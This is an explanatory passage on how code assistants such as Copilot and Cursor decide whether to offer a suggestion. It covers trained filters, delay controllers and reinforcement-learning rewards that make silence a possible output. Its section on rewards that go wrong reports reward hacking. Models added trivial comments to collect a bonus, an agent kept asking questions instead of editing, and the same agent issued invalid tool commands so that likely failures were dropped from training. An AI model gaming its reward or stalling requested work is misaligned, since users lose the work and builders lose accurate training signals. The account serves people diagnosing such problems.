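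GitHub reported modest gains. GitHub (2023) credited a small model in the editor with a 4.5% reduction in unwanted suggestions. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* credited a later filter that used more information about the programmer with a 6% relative rise in the acceptance rate. Such a rise would increase a rate of 30% to 31.8%. Neither post defines an unwanted suggestion or describes how the company made the comparison.

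### Deciding before and after generation

Mozannar and colleagues designed a more elaborate filter, called conditional suggestion display from human feedback (CDHF), and report that GitHub built a minimal version of it into Copilot after seeing their work. CDHF uses two models that predict acceptance. One works before the language model has generated anything, which saves computing, and the other works afterwards, when it can also use the suggestion itself. The process has four steps:

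1. When the programmer pauses, the pre-generation model estimates the chance of acceptance from the code and the programmer's recent actions.
2. If that estimate is close enough to 0 or 100%, CDHF acts on it immediately. A low estimate means no call to the language model, and a high one means that CDHF will show whatever the language model produces.
3. If the estimate is less certain, the language model generates a suggestion, and the post-generation model makes a new estimate.
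4. CDHF shows the suggestion if the new estimate reaches a threshold, and otherwise hides it.

Suppose CDHF acts early on estimates below 10% or above 90%, and otherwise needs a 20% chance of acceptance after generation. Four pauses might then go as follows:

| Estimate before generation | Estimate after generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Not needed | Nothing generated |
| 25% | 8% | Generated but hidden |
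| 25% | 45% | Generated and shown |
| 93% | Not needed | Generated and shown |

CDHF has a threshold for each of the two estimates, which separates showing a suggestion from hiding it. A third threshold sets how certain the pre-generation model must be for CDHF to use its estimate alone. CDHF measures this certainty by entropy, which is 0 when an outcome is certain and 1 when its chance is 50%. Chances of 10% and 90% both have an entropy of 0.47, so an entropy limit of 0.47 would produce the early decisions in the example.

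The builder sets the thresholds by searching logged data for the combination that hides the most suggestions, provided that programmers rejected at least a chosen share of the hidden ones, such as 95%. The builder can also choose how often CDHF decides whether to hide a suggestion before generating it. Deciding early more often saves more computing, but early decisions are less accurate, so CDHF can hide fewer suggestions while still meeting the required share.

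This constraint replaces the individual time costs that Mozannar and colleagues could not predict. It applies to the hidden suggestions as a group, so with a 95% constraint, CDHF could hide some suggestions that had a 15% chance of acceptance if it also hid enough that had almost no chance. A builder who considers a 15% chance worth showing would therefore also need to limit the thresholds directly.

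### The test on logged suggestions

Mozannar and colleagues tested CDHF on their logs from 535 programmers by checking what the programmers had done with the suggestions it would have hidden.

| Setting | Suggestions hidden | Share of hidden suggestions that programmers had rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Some decisions before generation | 25.3% | 94.7% |
| All decisions after generation | 52.9% | 91.3% |

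In the 25.3% setting, CDHF also avoided generating 12.9% of suggestions. The constraint carried over well to new data. Thresholds set to meet a 95% target gave between 94.7% and 95.3% on the test data.

Programmers had rejected 77.5% of all the suggestions in the test data, so a filter that hid suggestions at random would have scored about 77.5% in the right-hand column. CDHF scored much higher, although it would still have hidden some suggestions that programmers accepted.

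On these figures, hiding 52.9% of suggestions would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to about 38%. Mozannar and colleagues give 45.6%, which they expected to be an overestimate. Their figure is too high partly because the formula subtracts too few of the accepted suggestions that CDHF would have hidden.

A replay of old logs also can't show how people would respond to the filter. If Copilot had hidden a suggestion, the programmer would have typed more, and the next suggestion would have followed different code and a different record of recent actions. Mozannar and colleagues said that only a study with users could show whether CDHF makes programmers more productive. They also warned that CDHF could hide useful suggestions if its training data did not cover a programmer's kind of work.

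A filter that uses recent actions as an input can also get stuck hiding suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a programmer who has rejected the last 30 suggestions and is therefore unlikely to accept the next. If the filter then hides everything, the programmer cannot accept any suggestions, so the record cannot improve. The filter could keep hiding suggestions after the programmer has moved on to work where they would help. A builder can prevent this by giving rejections less weight as they age.

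Programmers can also override the filter with the keyboard shortcut that Mozannar and colleagues recommended. If CDHF withheld a suggestion before it was generated, the programmer has to wait for the model to generate it. A builder who expects programmers to use the shortcut often may therefore prefer to generate suggestions first and then hide them, despite the extra computation.

### Filters trained on code instead of behaviour

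CDHF needs a large log of what programmers accepted and rejected, which a new product does not have. Sun, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Complete It!*, trained a filter without such a log. They took functions from public code, cut each at a random point, and had a language model continue from there. They scored each continuation by its similarity to the next ten tokens of the real code, using BLEU, which counts matching sequences. A small model then learned to predict this score from the code before the cut, so it could block unpromising requests before the language model generated anything.

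They first checked whether bad suggestions are predictable. They gave Copilot 383 pieces of unfinished Java code and judged 200 of its completions unhelpful. In 180 of these, the right completion depended on other code in the project that was missing from the prompt. In 155, the code gave no clear sign of what the programmer wanted to do next, and in 94 it used uninformative names such as "ss". Many cases had more than one of these problems. A better language model would not fix most of these completions, because the prompt lacks the necessary information.

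The best version of the filter blocked 20% of requests, and 97.4% of those would have produced completions that people judged unacceptable. The average acceptance rate rose from 27.4% to 33.0%. The filter took less than 5.2 milliseconds, while the two language models in the test took 1.7 and 3.9 seconds to write ten tokens.

The 97.4% can't be compared with CDHF's 94.7%, because "acceptance" here means that two of the researchers, who could see the original code, judged that a completion did the same job. They were not programming, so a suggestion could not interrupt their work. Sun and colleagues' filter can detect when the code gives the model too little context, but it has no information about whether the programmer wants help. It also learns the weaknesses of one language model, and Sun and colleagues trained a separate version for each model and programming language. The filter could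 suit a new product until the builder has collected enough records of real use.

A system can also decide to withhold the rest of a suggestion partway through generating it. *When Neural Code Completion Models Size up the Situation* (2024) describes a method that stops a completion when the rest looks likely to be wrong and keeps the part already written. The method preserved or improved the quality of completions at cautious settings, but a looser setting that cut their length by 28.1% also lowered their similarity to the real code by 15.1%.

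### A live test of filters

de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024), in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, tested filters on people at work. They trained them to let a request through in two situations: when the programmer had accepted an automatic suggestion, and when the programmer had asked for one with a keyboard shortcut, whether or not they accepted the result. The shortcut shows that the person wanted help at that moment, even if the language model then failed to provide it.

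For two weeks, 34 developers used a code-completion tool that applied one of five settings in each coding session. Four of the settings used a filter. One filter was a logistic regression modelled on Copilot's but trained on the tool's own data. The other three used a small language model that read the code around the cursor, and two of those also used information such as the time since the last completion.

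| Filter | Requests blocked | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, except for very short prompts | 2.2% | 1.42% |
| Copilot-style | 29.4% | 0.62% |
| Code only | 36.6% | 1.20% |
| Code and other facts, added at the last step | 34.4% | 1.44% |
| Code and other facts, added throughout | 39.4% | 1.03% |

The Copilot-style filter more than halved the acceptance rate, so it seems to have blocked better suggestions than it let through. The best filter blocked about a third of requests and left the acceptance rate almost unchanged. That saves computation, but blocking a third of requests at random would also leave the acceptance rate about the same.

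The Copilot-style filter had looked useful on logged data, where it correctly classified 66% of accepted automatic suggestions and 65% of rejected ones. It probably failed in the live test because the log came from a tool that made automatic suggestions only after certain characters, such as a full stop or an opening bracket. Requests anywhere else were manual, and the filter learned to let manual requests through. The live tool made automatic suggestions everywhere, so the filter may have approved requests in the middle of words and blocked some after a full stop, where people were more likely to accept suggestions.

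With 34 developers, a few heavy users could shift these rates considerably. The tool also offered only single-line suggestions from small language models, and its acceptance rates were far below Copilot's. But the test shows that a filter's results on old logs may not hold if the builder also changes when the tool requests suggestions.

### Waiting for a pause

A good suggestion can come at a bad moment, such as when the programmer is halfway through typing a word. It may then be better to wait a second than to discard the suggestion. Whether to withhold a suggestion depends mainly on whether it would help, while whether to delay it depends on what the programmer is doing. If the programmer starts typing again during the delay, the assistant can avoid generating a suggestion that would have been out of date. However, a programmer who has stopped because they want a suggestion has to wait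 longer for it.

*Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* describes a controller that adjusts this delay. Once a minute, a language model uses a summary of the programmer's activity and recent code changes to classify the work as writing code or debugging. In a test on 100 one-minute intervals, its classifications matched the researchers' hand labels more than 84% of the time. The classification sets the range of possible delays, which is 0.8 to 1.4 seconds for writing code and 1.0 to 1.6 seconds for debugging. The researchers chose these ranges so that most ordinary gaps between keystrokes would be too short to trigger a suggestion.

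Within each range, the delay depends on the share of suggestions that the programmer accepted in the last minute:

delay = midpoint of the range − 0.3 × *S*

Here *S* is −1 if the programmer accepted nothing and +1 if the programmer accepted everything. Between those extremes, it follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at an acceptance rate of 15%, so the delay is most sensitive to changes around that rate. The formula gives these delays:

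| Accepted in the last minute | Delay when writing code | Delay when debugging |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.40 seconds | 1.60 seconds |
| 15% | 1.17 seconds | 1.37 seconds |
| 30% | 0.93 seconds | 1.13 seconds |
| 50% | 0.82 seconds | 1.02 seconds |
| 100% | 0.80 seconds | 1.00 seconds |

A programmer may see only a few suggestions in a minute, so a single keystroke can raise the acceptance rate from 0% to 50%. The controller therefore changes the delay by at most 0.1 seconds at each update. It also treats a minute with no suggestions as a minute with no acceptances, which is questionable because someone who spends several minutes reading will return to the longest delay, even if they accepted every suggestion before the break.

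The researchers tried three approaches in turn, each for at least two weeks. They counted a rejection as blind if it came within 0.3 seconds, too soon for the programmer to have read the suggestion.

| Delay | Suggestions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Share of rejections that were blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,460 | 267 | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Fixed | 1,225 | 189 | 15.4% | 1.3% |
| Adaptive | 1,032 | 192 | 18.6% | 0.36% |

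The first increase in the acceptance rate is too large to be due to chance, but it partly reflects how often the assistant made suggestions. With no delay, the assistant made one after every keystroke, so a programmer who typed ten characters could reject ten suggestions in two seconds. Waiting for a pause replaces these with one suggestion, which raises the acceptance rate even if the programmer gets no more help than before. The drop in blind rejections explains little of the increase, because removing all of them from the first phase brings its acceptance rate to only 5.3%.

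The saving in computing is clearer. With no delay, the assistant generated about 20 suggestions for each one accepted, compared with 6.5 with a fixed delay and 5.4 with an adaptive delay.

The evidence that adapting the delay is better than fixing it is weak. Only nine of the 25 people invited used the assistant enough to count as active users. The researchers did not randomly assign them to different delays, so the acceptance rate could have risen because they became used to the tool or moved on to different work. The fixed delay also varied from 0.6 to 1.4 seconds on different days, and the best single value might have worked as well as the adaptive controller.

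Programmers accepted 18.6% of suggestions with an adaptive delay and 15.4% with a fixed delay. This difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.045) only if the suggestions are treated as independent, and they are not, because the same nine people received them. In one adaptive session, a programmer accepted 74 of 266 suggestions. If the adaptive total includes that session, the acceptance rate for the rest is 15.4%, the same as with a fixed delay. A builder can reasonably conclude that an assistant should wait for a pause of about a second, but not that it needs a controller to vary the pause.

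A larger randomised experiment on a shorter delay was also inconclusive. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) tested removing a 200-millisecond wait before showing suggestions that the editor had already stored. Suggestions appeared 8.9% sooner on average, but no measure of how people used them changed significantly. The estimated increase in dismissals was 14%, plus or minus 26 percentage points, so the wait, which GitHub kept, could be preventing many interruptions or none.

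### Waiting for a finished piece of work

Some advice can wait much longer than a second. In Kuo and colleagues' field study of volunteered advice, the assistant first showed a small notification, and the developer could open the advice, dismiss it or ignore it. Developers opened 52% of the 155 offers that followed a commit, 46% of the 35 that followed a vague instruction to the AI, and 31% of the 39 that followed their rejection of an AI edit. These rates measure willingness to look at advice, not how often developers used it. Only 27% of participants considered the suggestions reliable.

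One developer in the preliminary interviews explained the appeal of waiting: "I separate writing code and optimizing it." Another participant said that the offers after declined edits felt "like advertisement". The pattern held over the five days, so unfamiliarity was probably not the only reason participants received those offers poorly.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the advice and the situation also changed. A developer who has just rejected one AI edit has a specific reason to doubt the next. To isolate timing, researchers could randomly assign developers to see advice prompted by a declined edit either immediately or after the next commit.

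Developers also took less time to accept or copy advice that the assistant volunteered, an average of 45 seconds against 101 seconds for advice they had requested in the chat. But 42% of the requested suggestions were example snippets, which developers had to adapt, compared with 15% of the volunteered ones. The rest were mostly edits that developers could apply directly. The faster response may therefore be due more to the form of the advice than to its timing.

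The participants were regular users of the company's AI tools, and the number of active machines fell from 18 on the first day to eight on the fifth. People who disliked the interruptions may have been more likely to stop, which would inflate the later engagement rates. A builder can still easily try holding general advice about code quality until a commit, since a delay of a few minutes does little harm there, though completions for the current line are needed sooner.

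### Not repeating an ignored suggestion

When a person ignores a suggestion, the system learns something about whether to show it again. In one version of Copilot, a suggestion that a programmer had neither accepted nor dismissed could reappear in a different form after the cursor moved. For example, grey text at the cursor might return as a proposed edit to a nearby line. GitHub's engineers changed the editor to prevent this, and tested the change by assigning users at random to have it or not. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports these effects, with the same language model in both groups:

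| Measure | Change | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed suggestions per user | −22.4% | ±8.9 points |
| Ignored suggestions per user | −5.8% | ±5.3 points |
| Accepted suggestions per user | −1.5% | ±5.9 points |
| Accepted characters still there after five minutes | +2.0% | ±6.1 points |
| Time until a suggestion appears | +4.3% | ±1.2 points |

Dismissals fell by more than a fifth, but acceptances and the amount of accepted code that people kept did not change significantly. Given the margin of error, acceptances could still have fallen by up to about 7%. The delay probably increased because the editor showed fewer suggestions from its local store, which appear faster than new ones.

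This is better evidence than the adaptive-delay study, because the groups differed only in the change under test. The rule is also much simpler than a trained filter, since it only has to recognise that two suggestions are the same, without estimating a probability. It depends on the assumption that people ignored the suggestion because they did not want it. Someone who was looking at another part of the screen might have wanted to see it again, so a builder could reasonably keep the suggestion available through a shortcut.

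### Filters and better models

A filter is easy to build and adjust. The Copilot filter used only a small set of weights and ran on the programmer's own computer. A builder can change the threshold in an afternoon, set different thresholds for different users, or switch the filter off if something goes wrong. A filter also works with a language model that the builder rents from another company and cannot retrain.

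The main limitation of filtering is that it can't improve the language model's suggestions. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions and 30 are right. If checking a suggestion takes 3 seconds and accepting a right one saves 15, as in the earlier example, the assistant saves a net 150 seconds. A perfect filter would show only the 30 right suggestions and save 360 seconds. A model that was right 50 times would save 450 seconds with no filter. No filter on the original model can match that, because there are only 30 right suggestions to show.

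Real filters are also far from perfect, partly because they have less information about the code than the model they filter. Jackson and colleagues thought a separate model to predict acceptance could work for Cursor, but they preferred to train the suggestion model itself, so that the decision whether to show a suggestion could use what that model had already learned about code.

A filter also needs retraining when the model behind it changes. If the new model does well at a task the old one did badly, a filter trained on the old model's suggestions will keep hiding suggestions for that task, and because people never see them, the log will contain no acceptances to correct the filter. After each change of model, the builder should therefore turn the filter off for a small random share of requests and retrain it on what people do with those suggestions.

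## Training a suggestion model to offer nothing

Developers who control the language model can train it to produce nothing when a suggestion would not help, instead of using a separate filter.

### Silence as an output

A model can be trained to stay silent only if silence is one of its possible outputs. GitHub's newest model for Copilot responds with a list of edits, and an empty response means that it suggests none. Some systems use a dedicated token for silence. *PASK* (2026) describes an assistant that reads a stream of messages and at each step produces one of three control tokens, which stand for staying silent, giving quick help, and giving fuller help that draws on its memory. In both designs, the model assigns silence a probability, which training can raise or lower.

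The simplest training method is supervised learning, in which the model learns to imitate examples. Some examples must show that the correct response is no suggestion, and these are hard to collect. GitHub's *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025) describes a first attempt that used pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review. The resulting model was too cautious and often did nothing, even though pull requests contain almost no cases where the right response was to leave the code alone. It was reluctant to touch unfinished code, probably because pull requests show only finished code. GitHub then recorded volunteers' editing sessions and trained on those.

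After the launch, some programmers complained that the model suggested edits before they wanted them. GitHub added more examples without an edit and adjusted the thresholds for showing a suggestion. The next table gives the results of the model's three updates in 2025, each compared with the version it replaced. The last column multiplies the first two, assuming the changes are relative.

| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate of hiding suggestions | Implied number accepted |
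|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

GitHub's May update, made in response to the complaints, removed almost a fifth of the suggestions without reducing the number programmers accepted. Each update also changed the model in other ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of the extra examples.

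GitHub points out that supervised learning can show a model what a good edit looks like but not what makes an edit bad. An example without an edit teaches the model to be silent in that situation, but not which of its own likely suggestions would have annoyed the programmer. Reinforcement learning teaches this because it scores the model's own output.

### Cursor's reward

In September 2025, Jackson and colleagues described how they used reinforcement learning to train Cursor Tab, the model that predicts a programmer's next change in the Cursor editor. They explain the method with an example in which the model should show a suggestion only if it has at least a 25% chance of being accepted. An accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is therefore positive only when its chance of acceptance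 is above 25%.

Training uses a policy gradient, a method that makes outputs more or less likely according to the reward they earn, without requiring the model to output its chance of success. The "policy" is the model's set of probabilities for its possible outputs, and the "gradient" is the direction in which to adjust the model's weights to raise the average reward.

Suppose the model meets 100 similar situations. It makes a suggestion in 60 of them and offers nothing in the other 40.

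| | If users accept 10% | If users accept 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, earning 0.75 each | 6 | 24 |
| Rejected, earning −0.25 each | 54 | 36 |
| Nothing offered, earning 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total reward | −9 | 9 |

Each accepted suggestion raises the probability of suggesting, and each rejected one lowers it by a third as much. At 10% acceptance, the decreases outweigh the increases, so the model will suggest less often, while at 40% it will suggest more often. After many rounds, the model should suggest almost always when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and almost never when it is below.

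This depends on the model trying both options. If it makes a suggestion in nearly every situation, it gets few chances to learn from staying silent and changes slowly. That is one reason to begin with supervised examples of silence.

### Why the data must be recent

The calculation is valid only for suggestions from the model being adjusted. Suppose that, after several updates, the model makes a suggestion in only five of the 100 situations with 10% acceptance. If training reused the old log, it would keep counting 54 rejections, most of which the new model would not have caused. The adjustments would be too strong and could suppress suggestions in similar situations where programmers would have welcomed them. The old log also lacks reactions to suggestions that only the new model would make.

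Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. Jackson and colleagues report that releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so on average at least 25 million arrive in that time. A company with a few thousand users could not gather data nearly as fast, and would need another source of rewards, such as a second language model that grades suggestions.

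### What Cursor reported

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative and the number of requests was the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. Suppose the old acceptance rate was 30%. For every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, the results would be:

| | Old model | New model |
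|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |

On these assumptions, programmers rejected 30% fewer suggestions and lost almost nothing. Withholding suggestions could explain this on its own only if the model withheld 210 without losing any that users would have accepted. The remaining suggestions probably improved too.

The 30% is only an illustration, because Cursor did not publish the old acceptance rate. It also did not say how it compared the two models, how many people took part, or how uncertain the figures are. The reward it uses in practice also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. Cursor has not published that formula or said whether its true target is 25%. Without knowing the size of the suggestions, one can't tell whether the model became better at withholding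 suggestions or began to offer shorter, safer edits. Like the time formula for Copilot, the example reward does not account for errors that the programmer accepts without noticing.

### When it pays to wait for another letter

An assistant that stays silent now can often make a better suggestion a moment later, when the person has typed more. Cursor's example leaves this out, because it compares showing a suggestion with getting nothing. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) studies this by treating text entry as a series of decisions. After each letter, a language model proposes a way to finish the word, and a second model either shows it or chooses an action called "wait".

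Their reward counts the time saved, measured in letters typed. For a suggestion of *L* letters it is

- (1 − *α*)*L* − *β* if the user accepts
- −*αL* − *β* if the user ignores it
- 0 for waiting

Here *α* is the effort of reading one letter and *β* is the fixed effort of looking at a suggestion, both relative to the effort of writing one letter. The researchers first assumed that writing a letter takes 521 milliseconds, reading one takes 40, and looking at a suggestion takes 60, which makes *α* about 0.08 and *β* about 0.12.

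If the model considers only the present step, it should show a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above *α* + *β*/*L*. For six letters this is about 10%. Now suppose that the next letter will settle which word the user wants. By waiting, the model gives up only one letter's worth of saving if its guess was right, and avoids the whole reading cost if it was wrong. The threshold becomes

(*αL* + *β*) / (1 − *α* + *αL* + *β*)

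which is 38% for six letters. Looking ahead can therefore make a large difference to the right threshold.

Chitnis and colleagues worked out when it changes the decision for two equally likely words, such as "this" and "they" after the user has typed "th". The table gives the total number of letters the user can expect to save if the model shows an ending now and if it waits for the next letter. In both cases, the model can show the correct ending once the user has typed that letter.

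| Effort of reading one letter (*α*) | Show now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

When reading takes little time compared with writing, the model should guess at once. When reading a letter takes 40% as long as writing one, it should wait. A model that looked only at the present step would still guess, because the guess alone has a small positive value of 0.085. Using the 500 most likely words according to their language model, Chitnis and colleagues found that looking ahead changed the decision most often when *α* was between 0.3 and 0.4, but even then in only about 2% of situations.

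In simulations with an ideal user, who makes no typing errors and accepts every correct suggestion, reinforcement learning brought no clear benefit. The best learned policy averaged a reward of 9.37 ± 0.17, compared with 9.27 ± 0.18 for a fixed threshold of 30% that the researchers had tuned on other sentences. The learned policy may have had little left to gain because tuning a threshold can capture much of the value of waiting without explicit planning. Another learned policy saved the most letters but received a lower reward because it showed too many wrong suggestions.

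With *α* at 0.4, looking ahead did help one of the learning methods, raising its average reward from 2.65 to 3.14. It still did worse than a fixed threshold, now tuned to 70%. Chitnis and colleagues thought this was because the learned policy did not receive the language model's probabilities as an input. Looking ahead can therefore work better than considering only the present step when reading suggestions takes a lot of effort and the next few letters are likely to be informative, but it did not beat a well-tuned threshold in this study.

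They also measured how much reading suggestions slows typing, by having nine people type 42 sentences on a keyboard with and without suggestions. A correct suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50, and the delay did not grow with the suggestion's length. When they added these delays to the simulation, the best threshold was zero, which means the system should always show its top guess. They doubted that people would want this, since earlier research found that users' preferences depend on more than speed.

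The zero threshold also depends on a questionable conversion. The delays came from keyboard typing, but the simulation divided them by 521 milliseconds a letter, a figure for a device that detects handwriting from muscle signals. For someone who types a letter every 150 milliseconds, the delay from a wrong suggestion is a third of the time it takes to type a letter, instead of a tenth. The suggestions were also single words in sentences that people were copying, so people only had to recognise a word they already had in mind. A translator or programmer has to judge whether a suggestion is right, which takes much longer.

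### GitHub's unified model

Copilot suggests three kinds of edit. A completion continues the code at the cursor. A next edit suggestion changes code nearby, from two lines before the cursor to five lines after it. A long-distance suggestion changes code elsewhere in the file or in another file. Until 2026, Copilot used a separate model for each kind and tried them in a fixed order, starting with completion. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* gives an example in which a programmer types "Fa". The old system completes it to "FastingPenguin", while the new model, which handles all three kinds of edit, corrects it to "Fish".

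Combining the models also changes the decision to offer nothing. A completion model can only choose between completing the line and doing nothing, even if the programmer needs a correction. The unified model can choose between doing nothing and any of the three kinds of edit. It can also put several edits in one response, so after each edit it must either add another or stop, and offering nothing amounts to stopping before the first edit.

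GitHub's engineers trained the model in two phases: the first covered nearby and long-distance edits, and the second added completions. The first phase began with supervised learning on 17,454 examples, of which 45% had no edit. The engineers had compared mixtures with 50%, 45% and 35%. They then used reinforcement learning on 65,914 examples, of which 20.9% had no edit. In some of these no-edit examples the programmer's intention was unclear, and in others an edit was clearly unwanted.

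The share is lower in reinforcement learning because the examples are used differently. In supervised learning, the model learns to copy the response in each example, so the share of empty responses directly affects how often it offers nothing. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses and a grader scores them. The model can also earn the reward by offering nothing on some of the examples that contain an edit, so the 20.9% understates how often it can succeed that way.

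For each example, the model made eight attempts, each scored 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. Training then made the passing attempts more likely. If nearly all eight passed or nearly all failed, the engineers left the example out of that update because it gave little information about which response was better.

In the grader, the "reference" is the response stored with the example, and the judge is a general-purpose language model given written criteria.

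| Reference | Model's response | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | No edit | Always passes |
| No edit | An edit | Never passes |
| One or more edits | No edit | The judge of silence gives at least 0.5 out of 1 |
| One or more edits | An edit | The judge of edits gives at least 0.8 out of 1 |

Edits also had to pass automatic checks. For example, code that compiled before the edit had to compile afterwards. An edit did not have to match the reference, which the judge treated as one example of a good response.

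One judge scores silence and another scores edits, each with its own instructions and pass mark, so a score of 0.5 for silence is not directly comparable with 0.5 for an edit. The builder can loosen or tighten the standard for silence without changing the standard for edits. GitHub's engineers say that deciding whether to edit is a different question from judging an edit's quality, and that being lenient towards silence in ambiguous cases produced models that performed better with real users.

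For example, suppose the reference has no edit in 30% of a set of similar cases and an edit in the other 70%, and the model can't distinguish the two. When the reference has an edit, the model's edit passes 60% of the time, so suggesting an edit earns the reward in 42% of all cases. Silence always passes when the reference has no edit. If a strict judge also accepts silence in 10% of the cases with an edit, silence passes in 37% of all cases, and the model learns to suggest an edit. If a lenient judge accepts it in 30% of the cases with an edit, silence passes in 51% of all cases, and the model learns to suggest nothing. A judge that always accepted silence would teach the model never to suggest anything, since silence would always earn the full reward.

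This lesson about leniency comes from engineers who tried many versions. GitHub gives no figures for the benefit and describes no experiment that changed only the judge's strictness.

Reinforcement learning made the model better at choosing which suggestions to withhold. In a test on past suggestions, the supervised model was 1.6 times as likely to drop a suggestion that a programmer had rejected as one that a programmer had accepted. After reinforcement learning, it was 2.2 times as likely. However, the engineers had used the same test cases to refine the judge's instructions, so the improvement may be smaller on new cases.

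With real users, training the model to withhold suggestions did not remove the need to control how the editor displays them. When the final model replaced the existing pair of models with no other changes, dismissals rose by 12.2%, and the amount of accepted code still in place after 30 seconds fell by 13.3%. With changes to the editor as well, including the one that stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, dismissals were 10.1% lower than with the old pair, though this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures.

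### Rewards that go wrong

A model trained by reinforcement learning adopts whatever behaviour earns the reward, even when the builder intended something else. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can make a model suggest too much or too little.

GitHub's engineers wanted more responses with several related edits, since the editor can show the second edit without calling the model again. They tried adding a bonus to the judge's score. In one version, a response that the judge scored at least 0.7 gained 0.1 for two edits or 0.2 for three or more, and a response with only one edit lost 0.1. Suppose a single good edit scores 0.8, and adding a pointless comment as a second edit lowers the score to 0.7. After the adjustments, the response with the pointless comment gets 0.8 and the better response gets 0.7.

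The models did learn to add trivial comments. The engineers compared nine versions trained with a bonus and nine without. The versions with the bonus had a higher median number of edits (1.41 versus 1.33), but a language model judged a smaller share of their suggestions acceptable (30.7% versus 34.4%). The versions differed in other ways too, so the bonus may not account for the whole difference. The engineers removed the bonus and left the judge to assess how many edits a response should contain.

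The opposite problem appeared when the engineers also tried using the model from the first phase for completions. Programmers accepted 22% fewer suggestions, and the amount of accepted code they kept for at least 30 seconds fell by 19%. The engineers suspected that many completions were too short. A programmer might accept a promising first line and then rewrite it because the rest was missing.

They responded by adding 908 training examples, each repeated ten times, in which a language model had rewritten a short completion to be complete. They also added a second judge that checks completeness. It rejects a completion that gives only a function's first line when the reference also has the body, and it rejects a test that checks nothing. A shorter completion can still pass if it does the whole job. After these changes, the average insertion grew from 38 characters to 59. Several later versions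 still produced less accepted code than the old pair of models, so length was only part of the problem.

A completeness check can also lead a model to withhold useful partial suggestions. Suppose a model can reliably write the first line of a function but usually gets the body wrong. The first line alone fails the check, so the model's best option may be to offer nothing, although the line would have helped. The check does not seem to have increased empty responses from GitHub's model overall. Their share on a set of recorded situations fell from 55% to 47% after the second phase, which added many examples of completions. But a builder who adds such a check should look separately at situations where a partial suggestion is useful.

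A reward for working code can also encourage unwanted suggestions. When a programmer types "def" to begin a function in Python, the file is invalid until they finish the line. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* (2026) reports that a model may suggest an edit just to make the file runnable again. GitHub's compilation check avoids rewarding this directly, because the check applies only if the code compiled before the edit.

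Cursor had a different problem with Composer, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's instructions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026). Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when an instruction is ambiguous, but the reward never gave it a reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with an edit fell sharply. The engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, though they do not say how.

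For example, suppose a successful edit earns 1, a failed one −1, and a question 0. On a task where the agent has a 40% chance of success, an edit earns −0.2 on average, so the agent asks. That is sensible if the answer raises the chance of success, but if the chance stays at 40%, the agent keeps asking and the user never gets an edit. If each question earns −0.3 instead, the agent does better to try the edit. The penalty represents the user's time, as in LookOut, where an unwanted question had a negative value.

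Composer also learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid tool commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor originally discarded training cases that contained them. The engineers fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Discarding a case has the same effect as giving it a neutral score, so a builder has to check every way an attempt can drop out of the data, such as a timeout or a user closing the window. Tracking how often the model offers something during training also helps, because the average reward can rise even while that rate collapses.

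### Changing the threshold later

A model trained with Cursor's example reward learns whether a suggestion's chance of acceptance is above or below 25%. The reward doesn't train it to distinguish a 30% chance from a 90% chance, because it should make the suggestion in both cases. If the builder later wants a threshold of 50%, the model's probability of staying silent may be little help, and the builder may have to retrain the model.

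One solution is to have the model decide whether to speak before it writes any text. *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (2026) describes an assistant that watches video from a wearable camera while someone carries out a task. About every eight seconds, it produces a single token that means either "interrupt" or "silent", and it writes a message only if it interrupts. The builder can set a threshold on that token's probability. This approach raised the average of the F1 scores for interrupting and for staying silent by 0.249, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with generating the decision and message together.

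Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, go further and keep the rule for speaking outside the trained model, so that a builder can inspect and adjust it. Their model estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that the user would accept it. The assistant speaks if the probability of acceptance is at least

*F* / (*F* + *n* × *M*)

where *F* is the cost of an unwanted interruption, *M* the cost of missed help, and *n* the probability that the user needs help. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 50% when the need is certain and 80% when its probability is 25%.

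Training Qwen3-8B on 1,800 examples selected for good decisions and accurate probabilities improved its results on test recordings of people coding, writing and going about daily life. The trained model offered help in 99% of the cases where it was needed, up from 74% for the original model, and 23% of its interruptions were unwanted, down from 27%. Most of the gain therefore came from offering needed help, not from staying silent more often.

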